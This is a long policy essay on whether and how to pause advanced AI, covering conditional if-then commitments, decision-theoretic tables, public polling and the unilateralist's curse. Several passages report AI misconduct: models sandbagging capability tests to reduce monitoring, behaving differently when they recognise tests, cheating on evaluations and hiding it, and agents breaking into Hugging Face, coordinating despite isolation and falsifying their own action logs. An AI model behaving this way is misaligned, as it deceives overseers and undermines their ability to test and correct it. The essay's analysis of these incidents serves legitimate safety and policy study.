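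The demand for a ban has also reached mainstream British politics. A PoliticsHome opinion article, *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, called on Andy Burnham's new government to take the lead. On 30 November, Burnham proposed a more modest international agreement, which he calls the Manchester Compact. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four aims: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks and report incidents, independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and AI benefits the public. Burnham's central principle is that humans must always keep control of AI. Taken literally, this would forbid any system that its developers couldn't control, but he hasn't proposed a halt.

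Burnham wants the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to agree to the compact while Britain holds its presidency in 2027. The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, are both members, so an agreement would include them, but either could refuse. Trump had already dismissed international guardrails in September, when he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Burnham was also still asking for a compact a year after India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, asked the G20 for one in Johannesburg in November 2025, with human oversight and "safety by design", as The Telegraph India's *Modi urges global AI compact at G20 to curb misuse* reported.

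These events are therefore a reason to raise estimates considerably for audits and incident reporting, but only slightly for an enforceable pause. They also make time a larger part of feasibility. The leaders' summit is on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Burnham acknowledged the world couldn't wait until then to act. In *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet ‘swarm’ threat*, Devor quotes Amodei's worry in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. If he is right, that could happen at least two months before the leaders meet in Manchester.

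## Can a policy be made to depend on evidence still to come?

People who disagree about the risk of AI may still agree about what to do if a particular sign of danger appears. For example, they might support a rule that would halt work on any AI system able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Someone who expects such a system next year can support the rule because it will take effect soon, and someone who expects none for decades can support it because it will impose almost no burden until then. A government that refuses to slow AI down today could also adopt the rule without changing its mind about the present danger.

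### What a warning is worth

In the running example, let a catastrophe again be a loss of 100, and let a ban prevent it at a cost of 30. The decision-maker, who puts the risk at 10%, expects to lose 10 by going ahead and 30 by supporting the ban, so they go ahead. Now imagine a perfectly reliable sign, which would appear in good time if AI were heading for catastrophe and would never appear otherwise. If governments imposed the ban only when they saw the sign, the decision-maker's expected loss would be

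0.1 × 30 = 3.

This is 7 less than the loss from going ahead regardless. The difference is the value of information, meaning how much a person expects to gain by learning something before they choose. The pessimist's expected loss also falls, from 30 to 28.5, and the optimist's falls from 0.1 to 0.03. All three should therefore prefer the conditional rule to the policy they would otherwise choose.

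Real signs are less reliable. Suppose the sign appears in time in only 80% of dangerous worlds, and also appears in 10% of safe ones. For someone who puts the risk at p, the conditional rule then has an expected loss of

p × (0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 100) + (1 − p) × 0.1 × 30.

| Policy | Optimist (0.1%) | Decision-maker (10%) | Pessimist (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead regardless | 0.1 | 10 | 95 |
| Ban now | 30 | 30 | 30 |
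| Ban if a perfect sign appears | 0.03 | 3 | 28.5 |
| Ban if an imperfect sign appears | 3.0 | 7.1 | 42 |

The decision-maker still gains from the rule, but both authorities now prefer their own policies. The pessimist fears the missed warnings, which account for 19 of the 42. Almost all the optimist's loss comes from false alarms. The sign wouldn't change either authority's mind. If it appeared, the optimist's estimate would rise only from 0.1% to 0.8%, and if it didn't, the pessimist's would fall only from 95% to 81%. A person can always ignore evidence too weak to change their decision, but committing to act on it can leave them worse off.

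The pessimist would accept a sign that gave no false alarms only if it missed fewer than about 1 in 44 dangerous cases. The optimist would accept a sign that missed nothing only if it gave a false alarm in fewer than about 1 in 428 safe cases. The optimist would accept more false alarms if the response were less harmful. If a short pause with a loss of 1 were enough to remove the danger, the optimist could accept false alarms in almost 10% of safe cases. But a less harmful response would not reduce the number of dangerous cases the sign misses.

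### Conditional pauses and if-then commitments

During a 2023 online debate about whether to halt AI development, some participants argued for conditional pauses. Under such a policy, developers would have to stop improving a system once it reached a set level in standard tests. For example, they might have to stop when it could perform 80% of the steps needed to copy itself and survive on other computers, at least 80% of the time. They could continue only after showing that they had the danger under control.

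A later pause would give safety researchers more capable systems to study, and clearer evidence of danger might make governments willing to pause for longer. Supporters also expected wider backing, because most people agree that nobody should build very dangerous AI and no company would have to stop anything it was already doing. They granted that an immediate halt is easier to explain and harder to evade. One critic replied that treaties take years to negotiate, so governments that wait for alarming test results before they start negotiating will finish too late. This is a reason to agree on the rule early, even if its conditions may not be met for years.

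Holden Karnofsky backed conditional rules, although he would have preferred an immediate pause. In his 2023 post *We're Not Ready*, quoted in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI at somewhere between 10% and 90% if people developed it soon. But he doubted that enough people would join a coalition for an immediate pause, because many found the risk far-fetched, others thought developers would deal with it in time, and others cared more about keeping the United States ahead. He thought all of these people could agree that certain conditions would justify a pause.

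Karnofsky set out the idea more fully in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). An if-then commitment specifies a capability, which he calls a tripwire, and the protections a developer must have in place before any model reaches it. If the protections aren't ready, the developer delays releasing the model and, if necessary, stops developing it. In his main example, the tripwire is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. A developer could release a model with this ability only if determined users reliably failed to get such advice from it, and could store it only where terrorists were very unlikely to steal it.

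Nobody can test this tripwire directly, since doing so would mean making the weapon. Developers use easier tests, such as questions about biology, and can leave a buffer by acting when the results suggest the tripwire is near. A buffer means fewer missed warnings but more false alarms. Karnofsky describes how a test may understate a model's ability, which might appear only when someone prompts the model differently or gives it better tools, or overstate it because the model has memorised similar problems.

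Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic published the first company policy of this kind in September 2023 and that 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union built on these policies. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level.

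Anthropic argued that it would fall behind if it slowed down alone, and that less responsible companies could then take the lead. It also said the old policy had given it a reason not to find that a model had reached a higher level, because that finding could force the company to stop. Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic and is married to its president, led the revision. He had come to think there was a wide gap between being unable to show that a risk is low and being able to show that it is high. In May 2025, Anthropic had activated stronger protections against weapons misuse because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large experiment, he said the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

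Much of the argument since then has been about whether the company had ever committed itself. An escape clause in the earlier policy let Anthropic weaken its protections if a competitor was about to reach the same level without them. Karnofsky points out that he had always written about such clauses, and had expected these policies to work mainly by leading to regulation. But one commenter under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls more than a dozen conversations in which Anthropic employees described the policy as binding. The commenter adds that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. Williams and Freund think an honest statement is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep, though they expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks.

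A voluntary commitment is therefore least reliable when keeping it would hurt the company most. A law with the same rule would also bind competitors, and so remove Anthropic's main reason for dropping the commitment, at least in countries that adopted the law.

Companies also decide for themselves whether they have reached a threshold. Under the February policy, one of Anthropic's thresholds is a model that can compress two years of AI progress into one. In November, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, argues that after this report, Anthropic couldn't confidently say that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was below its autonomy threshold. METR's estimate was for a different internal model of roughly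 similar ability, so it doesn't prove that Anthropic was wrong. But a pause could depend on whether a rough estimate is 1.9 or 2.1, and the company that would have to pause is a poor judge of that.

Anthropic has since paused anyway, but only the general release of new advanced models, which it stopped on 30 November so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*), which is weak evidence that a pause may cost a company less than it fears. But a company that stops releases can still develop stronger models and use them internally. In its October roadmap, Anthropic accepts that rules on releasing dangerous models may need to be combined with rules on the pace of research, and promises a policy framework on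 this by 15 January 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*).

### Bostrom's model with safety tests

Bostrom adds safety tests to his timing model, which weighs the benefit of a safer launch against the deaths that occur during the wait. In this version, people don't know how dangerous the system is. When it is first ready to launch, its risk could be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Bostrom treats these levels as equally likely, so the average risk is 50%. Safety work then lowers the risk, quickly at first and more slowly later, and researchers run another test each time the risk has fallen by a further fifth. The system fails a test with a probability equal to its risk at that moment.

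Even one result can change the estimate considerably. After a pass, each level r becomes more or less likely in proportion to 1 − r, the chance that a system at that level would pass. Leaving aside the safety work between tests, the new average risk is

Σ r(1 − r) / Σ (1 − r) = 0.685 / 3.5 ≈ 20%.

Two passes would lower the estimated risk from 50% to about 12%, while a failure on the first test would raise it to 80%. The tests are much better at telling very dangerous systems from very safe ones than at distinguishing between moderate risks. A system with a 1% risk is 99 times as likely to pass as one with a 99% risk, but a system with a 10% risk is only 1.125 times as likely to pass as one with a 20% risk.

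Bostrom then calculates the best policy for every possible series of test results. People decide after each result whether to launch or keep working, rather than fixing a launch date in advance. They usually wait at least a short time, because safety work is most productive soon after the system is ready. If the system's initial risk wasn't high, they typically launch within a year or two, but they wait longer if it keeps failing tests. They do better than people who start with the same seven possibilities but have no tests, launching sooner in some versions of the model and at a lower risk in others.

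These results assume that systems do not conceal their behaviour during tests. Suppose instead that every system recognises half of its tests and makes sure to pass those. A failure would still raise the average estimate from 50% to 80%, but a pass would lower it to 40% rather than 20%. Concealment therefore weakens reassuring results much more than alarming ones.

Decision-makers also have to act on the results, which Bostrom considers crucial. A company that would launch after any result gains nothing from testing except ideas for further safety work. The pessimist would reject the assumption that all seven levels are equally likely. Someone who is certain the risk is 95% will attribute even several passes to luck.

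Another assumption is that the system can't cause a catastrophe before launch, which would let researchers test it for as long as they like. But in 2026, some of the most alarming behaviour occurred during tests.

### Warnings that come too late or too often

The pessimist's main objection to a conditional policy is that no clear warning may come before it is too late. A system that understood its situation could behave well until people could no longer stop it. Anthropic accepts part of this argument in its risk report, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The report says that a model could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities to improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces.

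The optimist worries that false alarms will set off the trigger. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put five leading models through 475 test runs each, and all five cheated. Some looked up answers online or attacked systems unrelated to the task. Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, so a model could set off the trigger just by finding the answers.

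Both sides gained evidence from the events of July 2026. METR sent investigators to OpenAI to find out why its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 joined the attack. Many of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat the automatic scorer had received hacking tasks that were impossible by mistake.

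An optimist can point out that the agents were trying to pass a test, and that people discovered the attack long before anything like a catastrophe. A rule that treated every escape as an attempted takeover would have misclassified this attack, and would also have applied many times before. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that by May 2026 METR had documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from test environments and invented results.

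A pessimist can answer that the warning was nearly missed. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the agents had been hacking through other systems for two months without anyone noticing. The agents also researched how to change the records of their own actions, and Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the records they evaluated. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on AI models, including one that had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident that they would have detected any.

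In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the three, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), she felt it was more than halfway to a full AI takeover. This is a personal judgement. Kapoor and Narayanan read the same incident as a sign that dangerous behaviour will become obvious while the harm is still small. Even if they are right, a trigger works only if someone reports the behaviour, and reporting such incidents was still voluntary for companies in the United States when The Indian Express described the case in September.

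People can also see a sign they once considered alarming and carry on. The forum post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines a rule, written in 2020, that would have halted development if AI appeared to deceive people, broke out of a simple test environment or began to act as an agent. By the time of the post, AI had met or nearly met these conditions, and the post argues that developers should now do whatever they would have promised then. An optimist may be right that the conditions were poor signs of catastrophe, since none has followed. But if people lower their estimate of the danger each time AI meets a condition, no condition will ever lead to a pause. When they write a rule, they should therefore also record why each condition would matter and what evidence would show that it was a false alarm.

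AISI's response to an incident of its own was closer to what supporters of conditional pauses have in mind. During one of its hacking tests, AI agents went beyond their task and took action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest tests of this kind and named three changes it would make before resuming them: tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring and a review of how it designs tests. By 1 October, it had made the changes and could resume most of its testing, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The pause caused little disruption and had clear conditions for ending, so a false alarm would have done little harm. A pause by a whole industry would be far more disruptive, and competitors might refuse to join it.

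Reassuring test results have also become harder to interpret, because some models recognise that they are being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) puts the rate of this awareness at 1–2% for an older Claude model and 20.6% for experimental models. According to Business Standard, Anthropic's risk report warns that models may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect. Hobbhahn also describes experiments in which models did more covert harm when researchers removed their awareness of being tested, and less when researchers increased it.

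Recognising a test doesn't always change how a model behaves. A model that suspects it is being tested just as often in ordinary use might behave equally well in both settings. Testers therefore need to know how often it suspects a test when there isn't one. Until they do, a clean result should lower a decision-maker's estimate of the risk only slightly, while a bad result remains a serious warning. Monitoring, another way to catch dangerous behaviour, is also becoming less reliable. Developers typically have one AI agent review another's actions and written reasoning (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are getting worse, some faster than AISI had expected. A trigger that would have caught most dangerous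 systems in 2025 may therefore miss more of them in 2027.

It is therefore important to decide what happens if the tests are inconclusive. A government could let development continue unless someone finds a sign of danger, or it could stop development until someone produces good evidence of safety. If tests can reliably tell dangerous systems from safe ones, the two rules lead to nearly the same decisions. If the tests are uninformative, the first rule permits all development and the second bans it. The decision-maker then has to choose between the rules by going back to comparing their 10% with the restriction's threshold.

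## Does the answer depend on who is deciding?

Comparing a 10% risk with a threshold makes sense for someone choosing on behalf of everyone, but few decision-makers are in that position. A citizen's vote or a funder's grant adds a little to what other people are already doing. A public official uses the law, which binds people who disagree. The head of an AI company can take a step that affects everyone without asking anyone. These people could all put the risk at 10%, agree on how good or bad each outcome would be, and still have good reasons to act differently.

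### Happyville

Officials often face a public that disagrees with the experts. Portney (1992), in *Trouble in Happyville*, asked readers to imagine being the director of environmental protection in a town of 1,000 adults. Every resident suspects that a natural substance in the drinking water causes the town's high cancer rate, and would pay $1,000 a year to have it removed. The world's ten best risk assessors, including several who work for a campaign against environmental cancer, have tested the substance and found no sign that it causes cancer, even at much higher doses. They would stake their reputations on its being harmless. The director has explained this skilfully and often, but the residents distrust all officials and are still frightened.

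Economists usually measure a benefit by what people are willing to pay for it. By that measure, removing the substance would be worth $1 million a year. If only the residents' health counts, removing it is worth nothing. Portney asked his readers whether the right figure was $1 million, zero or something in between.

He then changed the story so that the substance came from industrial pollution and someone had sued the polluter. Would a reader who had answered $1 million also make the polluter pay $1 million a year in damages, although the experts still found no evidence of harm? Spending the money is easier to support when the residents pay for their own peace of mind than when somebody else has to. Most restrictions on AI resemble the lawsuit, because much of the burden falls on companies, their customers and patients waiting for new treatments, whether or not they share the fear.

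Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Regulation in Happyville*, modelled the choice of a well-meaning director who knows that the residents are wrong. A populist director maximises welfare according to the residents' beliefs, and therefore invests in cleaning the water. Salanié and Treich show that even a paternalistic director, who uses the director's own beliefs instead, may invest, because the director has to consider how the residents will respond.

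Suppose each resident spends $400 a year on bottled water, and three-quarters of them would go back to the tap if the town cleaned its water. Cleaning it would save the residents $300,000 a year without preventing any cancer. A paternalistic director should therefore be willing to spend up to $300,000 a year on it, and a populist one up to $1 million. But if the residents distrusted the cleaned water too, the paternalistic director would have no reason to spend anything.

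A related working paper, *Regulating an agent with different beliefs*, finds that in many situations the effect on policy depends on how far apart the regulator's and the public's beliefs are, not on which of them is more worried. In the water example, cleaning the water could help residents who wrongly fear it and waste money avoiding it, as well as residents who wrongly trust it and drink too much.

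The same reasoning can apply to AI. Suppose a catastrophe would be a loss of 100, an official puts the risk at 10%, and a testing law would remove all of that risk at a cost of 11. The official should narrowly reject the law, because it prevents an expected loss of only 10. But if many patients refuse useful medical AI out of fear, and independent tests would reassure them, that benefit might be worth another 2, which is enough to justify the law. An official who thinks the public trusts AI too much also has a reason to require tests, since more people are relying on systems that may be unsafe. This reasoning supports measures that make AI safer to use, but it gives little support to a ban, which would take away the products that people might otherwise learn to trust.

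A populist and a paternalist can still disagree about a ban. If an official puts the risk at 10% and constituents put it at 40%, the official would support a fully effective ban with a cost of 30 as a populist but oppose it as a paternalist. In Happyville, the paternalist can at least cite ten experts who all agree. The surveys show that AI experts disagree widely, so an official who overrules the public on AI is following some experts and rejecting others.

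### What Americans told pollsters in 2026

The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that, in an October AP-NORC Center survey, 64% of US adults said AI is developing too fast, 27% said its pace is about right and 8% said it is too slow. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published a week earlier, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Both polls followed weeks of news about rogue AI agents, but that news can't explain most of the unease about speed, because 63% already thought AI was advancing too quickly in February, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026).

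An official can't convert these answers into the public's p(doom), because someone could reasonably be very concerned whether they put the risk at 1% or 90%. People's priorities also seem inconsistent with their stated beliefs. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters, 27% of whom thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct. Only 6% of those voters named AI as one of their two most important issues.

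They may not hold the belief very firmly, or they may think nothing can be done. A truck driver who spoke to reporters covering the AP-NORC poll brought up the film *Terminator* and said he could do nothing to control how AI evolves. His main worry was losing his job. A populist official has to decide whether to follow what such people believe about extinction or what they want the government to work on first.

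People's answers about policy depend on the options they are offered. Quinnipiac offered four. According to El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, 47% wanted them to slow down, 14% preferred the present pace and 5% a faster one. In a September survey for Politico, described in Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 48% chose a pause and 31% chose to continue unabated. Many who chose a pause might have preferred a slowdown if the survey had offered one. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also concludes that Americans want to slow AI down but not stop it.

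Unlike the people in Portney's puzzle, respondents to these questions were not asked how much they would pay. Quinnipiac came closest by asking about independent safety standards for AI companies "even if it slows down AI development", which 86% supported. But 69% said it was important for the United States to keep competing with China. A populist official could therefore cite strong support for standards and a slower pace, but much weaker support for a ban.

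The polls also show that the public shares some of Happyville's distrust. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and about four in ten adults told AP-NORC that they trusted neither major party on AI. In *Designing a public regulation when risk perceptions differ comparing paternalism and populism*, Salanié and Treich (2005) suggest that authorities may fail to bring the public to agreement about risks because they lack credibility. Even if the optimist is right about AI, an official who merely repeats the optimist's reassurance will probably not convince many people, and tests by an independent body have a better chance of doing so.

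### Reasons the public can assess

A private citizen can defer to an expert simply because the expert has usually been right. An official who does the same uses the state's power over people who may never have heard of that expert. On a common view in political philosophy, governments owe the people they coerce reasons that those people could examine and challenge. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on this idea when they reject extinction forecasts as a basis for law. If a minister tells a company to stop work because a trusted adviser puts the risk at 95%, the company has nothing to examine except the adviser's reputation. An official might therefore privately put the risk at 30%, all things considered, but feel entitled to impose only the rules that the public evidence supports.

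One reply is that delaying AI regulation also imposes a risk on people without their consent, since nobody can avoid an AI catastrophe by declining to use AI. If a policymaker owes the public an explanation for restricting AI, they also owe one for letting companies risk everyone's lives. "An adviser I trust puts the risk at 0.1%" is no better an explanation than the pessimist's 95% estimate.

Defenders of the original argument can answer that a government has a stronger duty not to coerce people than to protect them from one another. That seems right for small risks, but governments already forbid many private activities that endanger bystanders, such as drunk driving. The answer is also weaker when the government funds AI projects or buys their products, because it then helps create the risk.

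The demand for public reasons therefore favours evidence that others can check, but it doesn't favour doing nothing. Anyone can look for gaps in a published argument, and outside specialists can check test results and incident reports, but nobody can check a bare probability. The demand also favours starting with rules that produce evidence, such as a duty to report incidents, since these need less justification than a ban and the evidence could later justify one.

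Happyville shows why public reasons can't simply mean reasons that the public accepts. The director has excellent evidence, but the residents reject it. If officials needed everyone's actual agreement, they could never correct a mistaken majority. Majority support also doesn't settle what the government owes the minority. The 86% who want safety standards give an official a democratic mandate, but a company that has to delay a product can still ask what danger the standards address.

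### The unilateralist's curse

The head of an AI company may need nobody's permission to train or release a system, and several rivals may be equally free. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* why this is dangerous even if everyone means well. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1859, a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two because he thought a few would do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

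When any member of a group can take a step alone, the person with the most favourable opinion of it decides for everyone. Suppose a step is harmful, each of N people has a probability p of wrongly judging it safe, and they make their judgements independently. The probability that at least one of them takes the step is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If ten companies are each wrong 10% of the time, independently of one another, the chance that at least one of them is wrong is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. The table gives the chance for other numbers of companies and other error rates.

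| Companies able to act | Each wrong 1% of the time | Each wrong 5% of the time | Each wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 2 | 2% | 10% | 19% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 41% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 65% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% | 88% |

Ten companies that are each wrong 1% of the time are together about as dangerous as a single company that is wrong 10% of the time. This calculation assumes that nobody is selfish, so the danger is greater if companies profit from going first. The danger is smaller if their mistakes are correlated. Leading AI companies hire similar people and read the same research, so they may often be right or wrong together. If all ten always reached the same verdict, the chance of a mistake would be only 1%.

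A company head can correct for the curse by taking rivals' judgements into account. Suppose a step is initially as likely to be safe as dangerous, and each company judges correctly 90% of the time. A head who judges the step safe should be 90% confident that it is. That confidence should fall to 50% if one equally reliable rival has independently judged the step dangerous, and to 10% if two have.

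Company heads should be more cautious even if they don't know what their rivals think. In one model by Bostrom and colleagues, each person estimates the value of a step with a typical error of 1, and the true values of such steps vary around zero by about the same amount. If only one person can act, they should do so when their estimate is above zero. If two people can act, each should do so only when their estimate is above 0.54, and if four can, only when it is above 1. This is because a person's decision matters only when everyone else has held back, and that is when the person's estimate is most likely to be too high.

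Commenters on the forum post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* point out that the basic calculation assumes people learn nothing from what others do. People who do learn from it will make fewer mistakes. But a rival's inaction is informative only if the rival could have acted, so a company that hasn't released a model because it isn't finished provides no evidence that releasing one is dangerous.

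The case for deferring to more cautious peers is strongest before an irreversible step. If a company can withdraw a faulty product, releasing it by mistake does limited harm, and delaying it by mistake may do about as much. But if people could permanently lose control of an AI by letting it improve itself without supervision, one mistaken decision to proceed may be enough to cause that, while a mistaken decision to wait can usually be corrected the following month.

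This kind of deference doesn't require the company head to change their mind about the risk. Bostrom and colleagues suggest the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". A head who puts the risk at 0.1% can keep that estimate and still hold back because most of their peers would. They could ask the other companies to vote, or imagine the result if a vote isn't possible. A majority vote in effect follows the middle estimate instead of the most optimistic one. A large group of American microbiologists did something similar by consensus in mid-1974, when they agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms) until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until February 1975, when participants at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

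A vote among AI companies would leave out some of the people most likely to object. Bostrom and colleagues note that people who consider a project harmful may never acquire the ability to carry it out, so a vote among those who have that ability may be biased in its favour. For example, people who think superintelligence will kill everyone seldom start companies to build it. Bostrom and colleagues also consider giving a vote to everyone affected, or to everyone competent to judge. A company head who takes this seriously should count the opinions of outside safety researchers and the public as well as those of rivals.

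A company that holds back can reduce the risk even though others may still go ahead. If one of ten companies has wrongly judged a step safe but holds back anyway, the chance of the harmful step falls from 100% to 61%, the chance that at least one of the other nine takes it. That is a considerable reduction for one company to achieve, but most of the danger remains unless the others adopt the same rule or a law imposes it on all of them. National laws can leave the same problem between countries, since the country with the most favourable view of the step is the most likely to allow it.

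### Blocking a useful step

The curse can also work against caution when any one party can block a project. If ten governments must all ratify a useful treaty, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it harmful, there is a 65% chance that at least one will block it. With five governments, the number that hold a veto in the UN Security Council, the chance is 41%.

In these cases, the person with the least favourable opinion of the project should hesitate. An optimistic company head who could block an industry agreement on safety testing should ask why everyone else supports it. A pessimistic official who could single-handedly keep a useful medical AI off the market should do the same. The curse is therefore a reason for optimists and pessimists alike to be suspicious of their own judgement when they alone would change the outcome for everyone.

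The most serious objection to this advice is that lone dissenters have done a lot of good. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the hopelessness of the American war in Vietnam. Most people with access to the documents presumably thought leaking them would be wrong, so Ellsberg would probably have lost if they had voted on it. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history might not have gone better if people had always followed their advice, and the essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this concession against them.

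Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful dissenters better than harmful ones, and that a wider electorate might have supported Ellsberg. They add that people in the past were often too deferential for other reasons, so some unilateral action brought them closer to the right amount of deference. For AI, the history of brave dissenters supports an employee who publishes evidence of danger much more than a company that starts an uncontrollable system, because only the employee leaves other people a chance to judge the danger for themselves.

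### Backing a neglected view

Citizens and funders usually add to a large effort that they don't control, so they should consider what the effort still lacks. Suppose donors spend $99 million a year on testing and safety research, which will help if AI progresses gradually, and $1 million on preparing for an international halt, which will help if it doesn't. A funder with another $1 million is 90% confident that progress will be gradual. Suppose also that doubling either budget adds one unit of value if that approach turns out to be the right one. The extra money would increase the testing budget by only about 1%, but would double the budget for a halt. The expected gains are

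testing: 0.9 × log₂(100/99) ≈ 0.013

halt: 0.1 × log₂(2/1) = 0.1.

On these assumptions, the funder should give the whole $1 million to the halt, even though they think it is 90% likely to be the wrong approach, because the money does nearly eight times as much good there. Money should go to the halt until it receives 10% of the total. A funder's grants are therefore a poor guide to their p(doom), and someone who disagrees with a pessimist about the risk can still be right to fund the pessimist's work.

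The result depends on the first few million dollars achieving more than later ones. If preparing for a halt needs at least $50 million to achieve anything, one more million may be useless. The funder should also check what others are planning, because the approach may end up with too much money if ten funders notice the same gap and all fill it.

The reason other funders have stayed away also matters. If few have looked at an idea, their absence is little evidence against it. But if many have studied it and declined, a funder who likes it may be in Thomas Austin's position, with the most favourable estimate in the group. Overestimating a project's value is tolerable when the worst outcome is wasted money, as with a study of how inspectors could monitor AI chips. When the project could do harm, for example by helping to bring about a badly designed ban, funders should give much more weight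 to the judgement of those who declined.

A view can be popular among citizens even if few of them make it a priority. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, but in Jain's survey only 6% of voters ranked AI among their top issues. A citizen may therefore help a cause more by spending an hour writing to a legislator than by giving another favourable answer in a poll. A referendum vote is different because it helps decide the whole policy. A citizen who thinks a ban would do more harm than good should vote against it, even if they also donate to researchers working out how a ban could be enforced.
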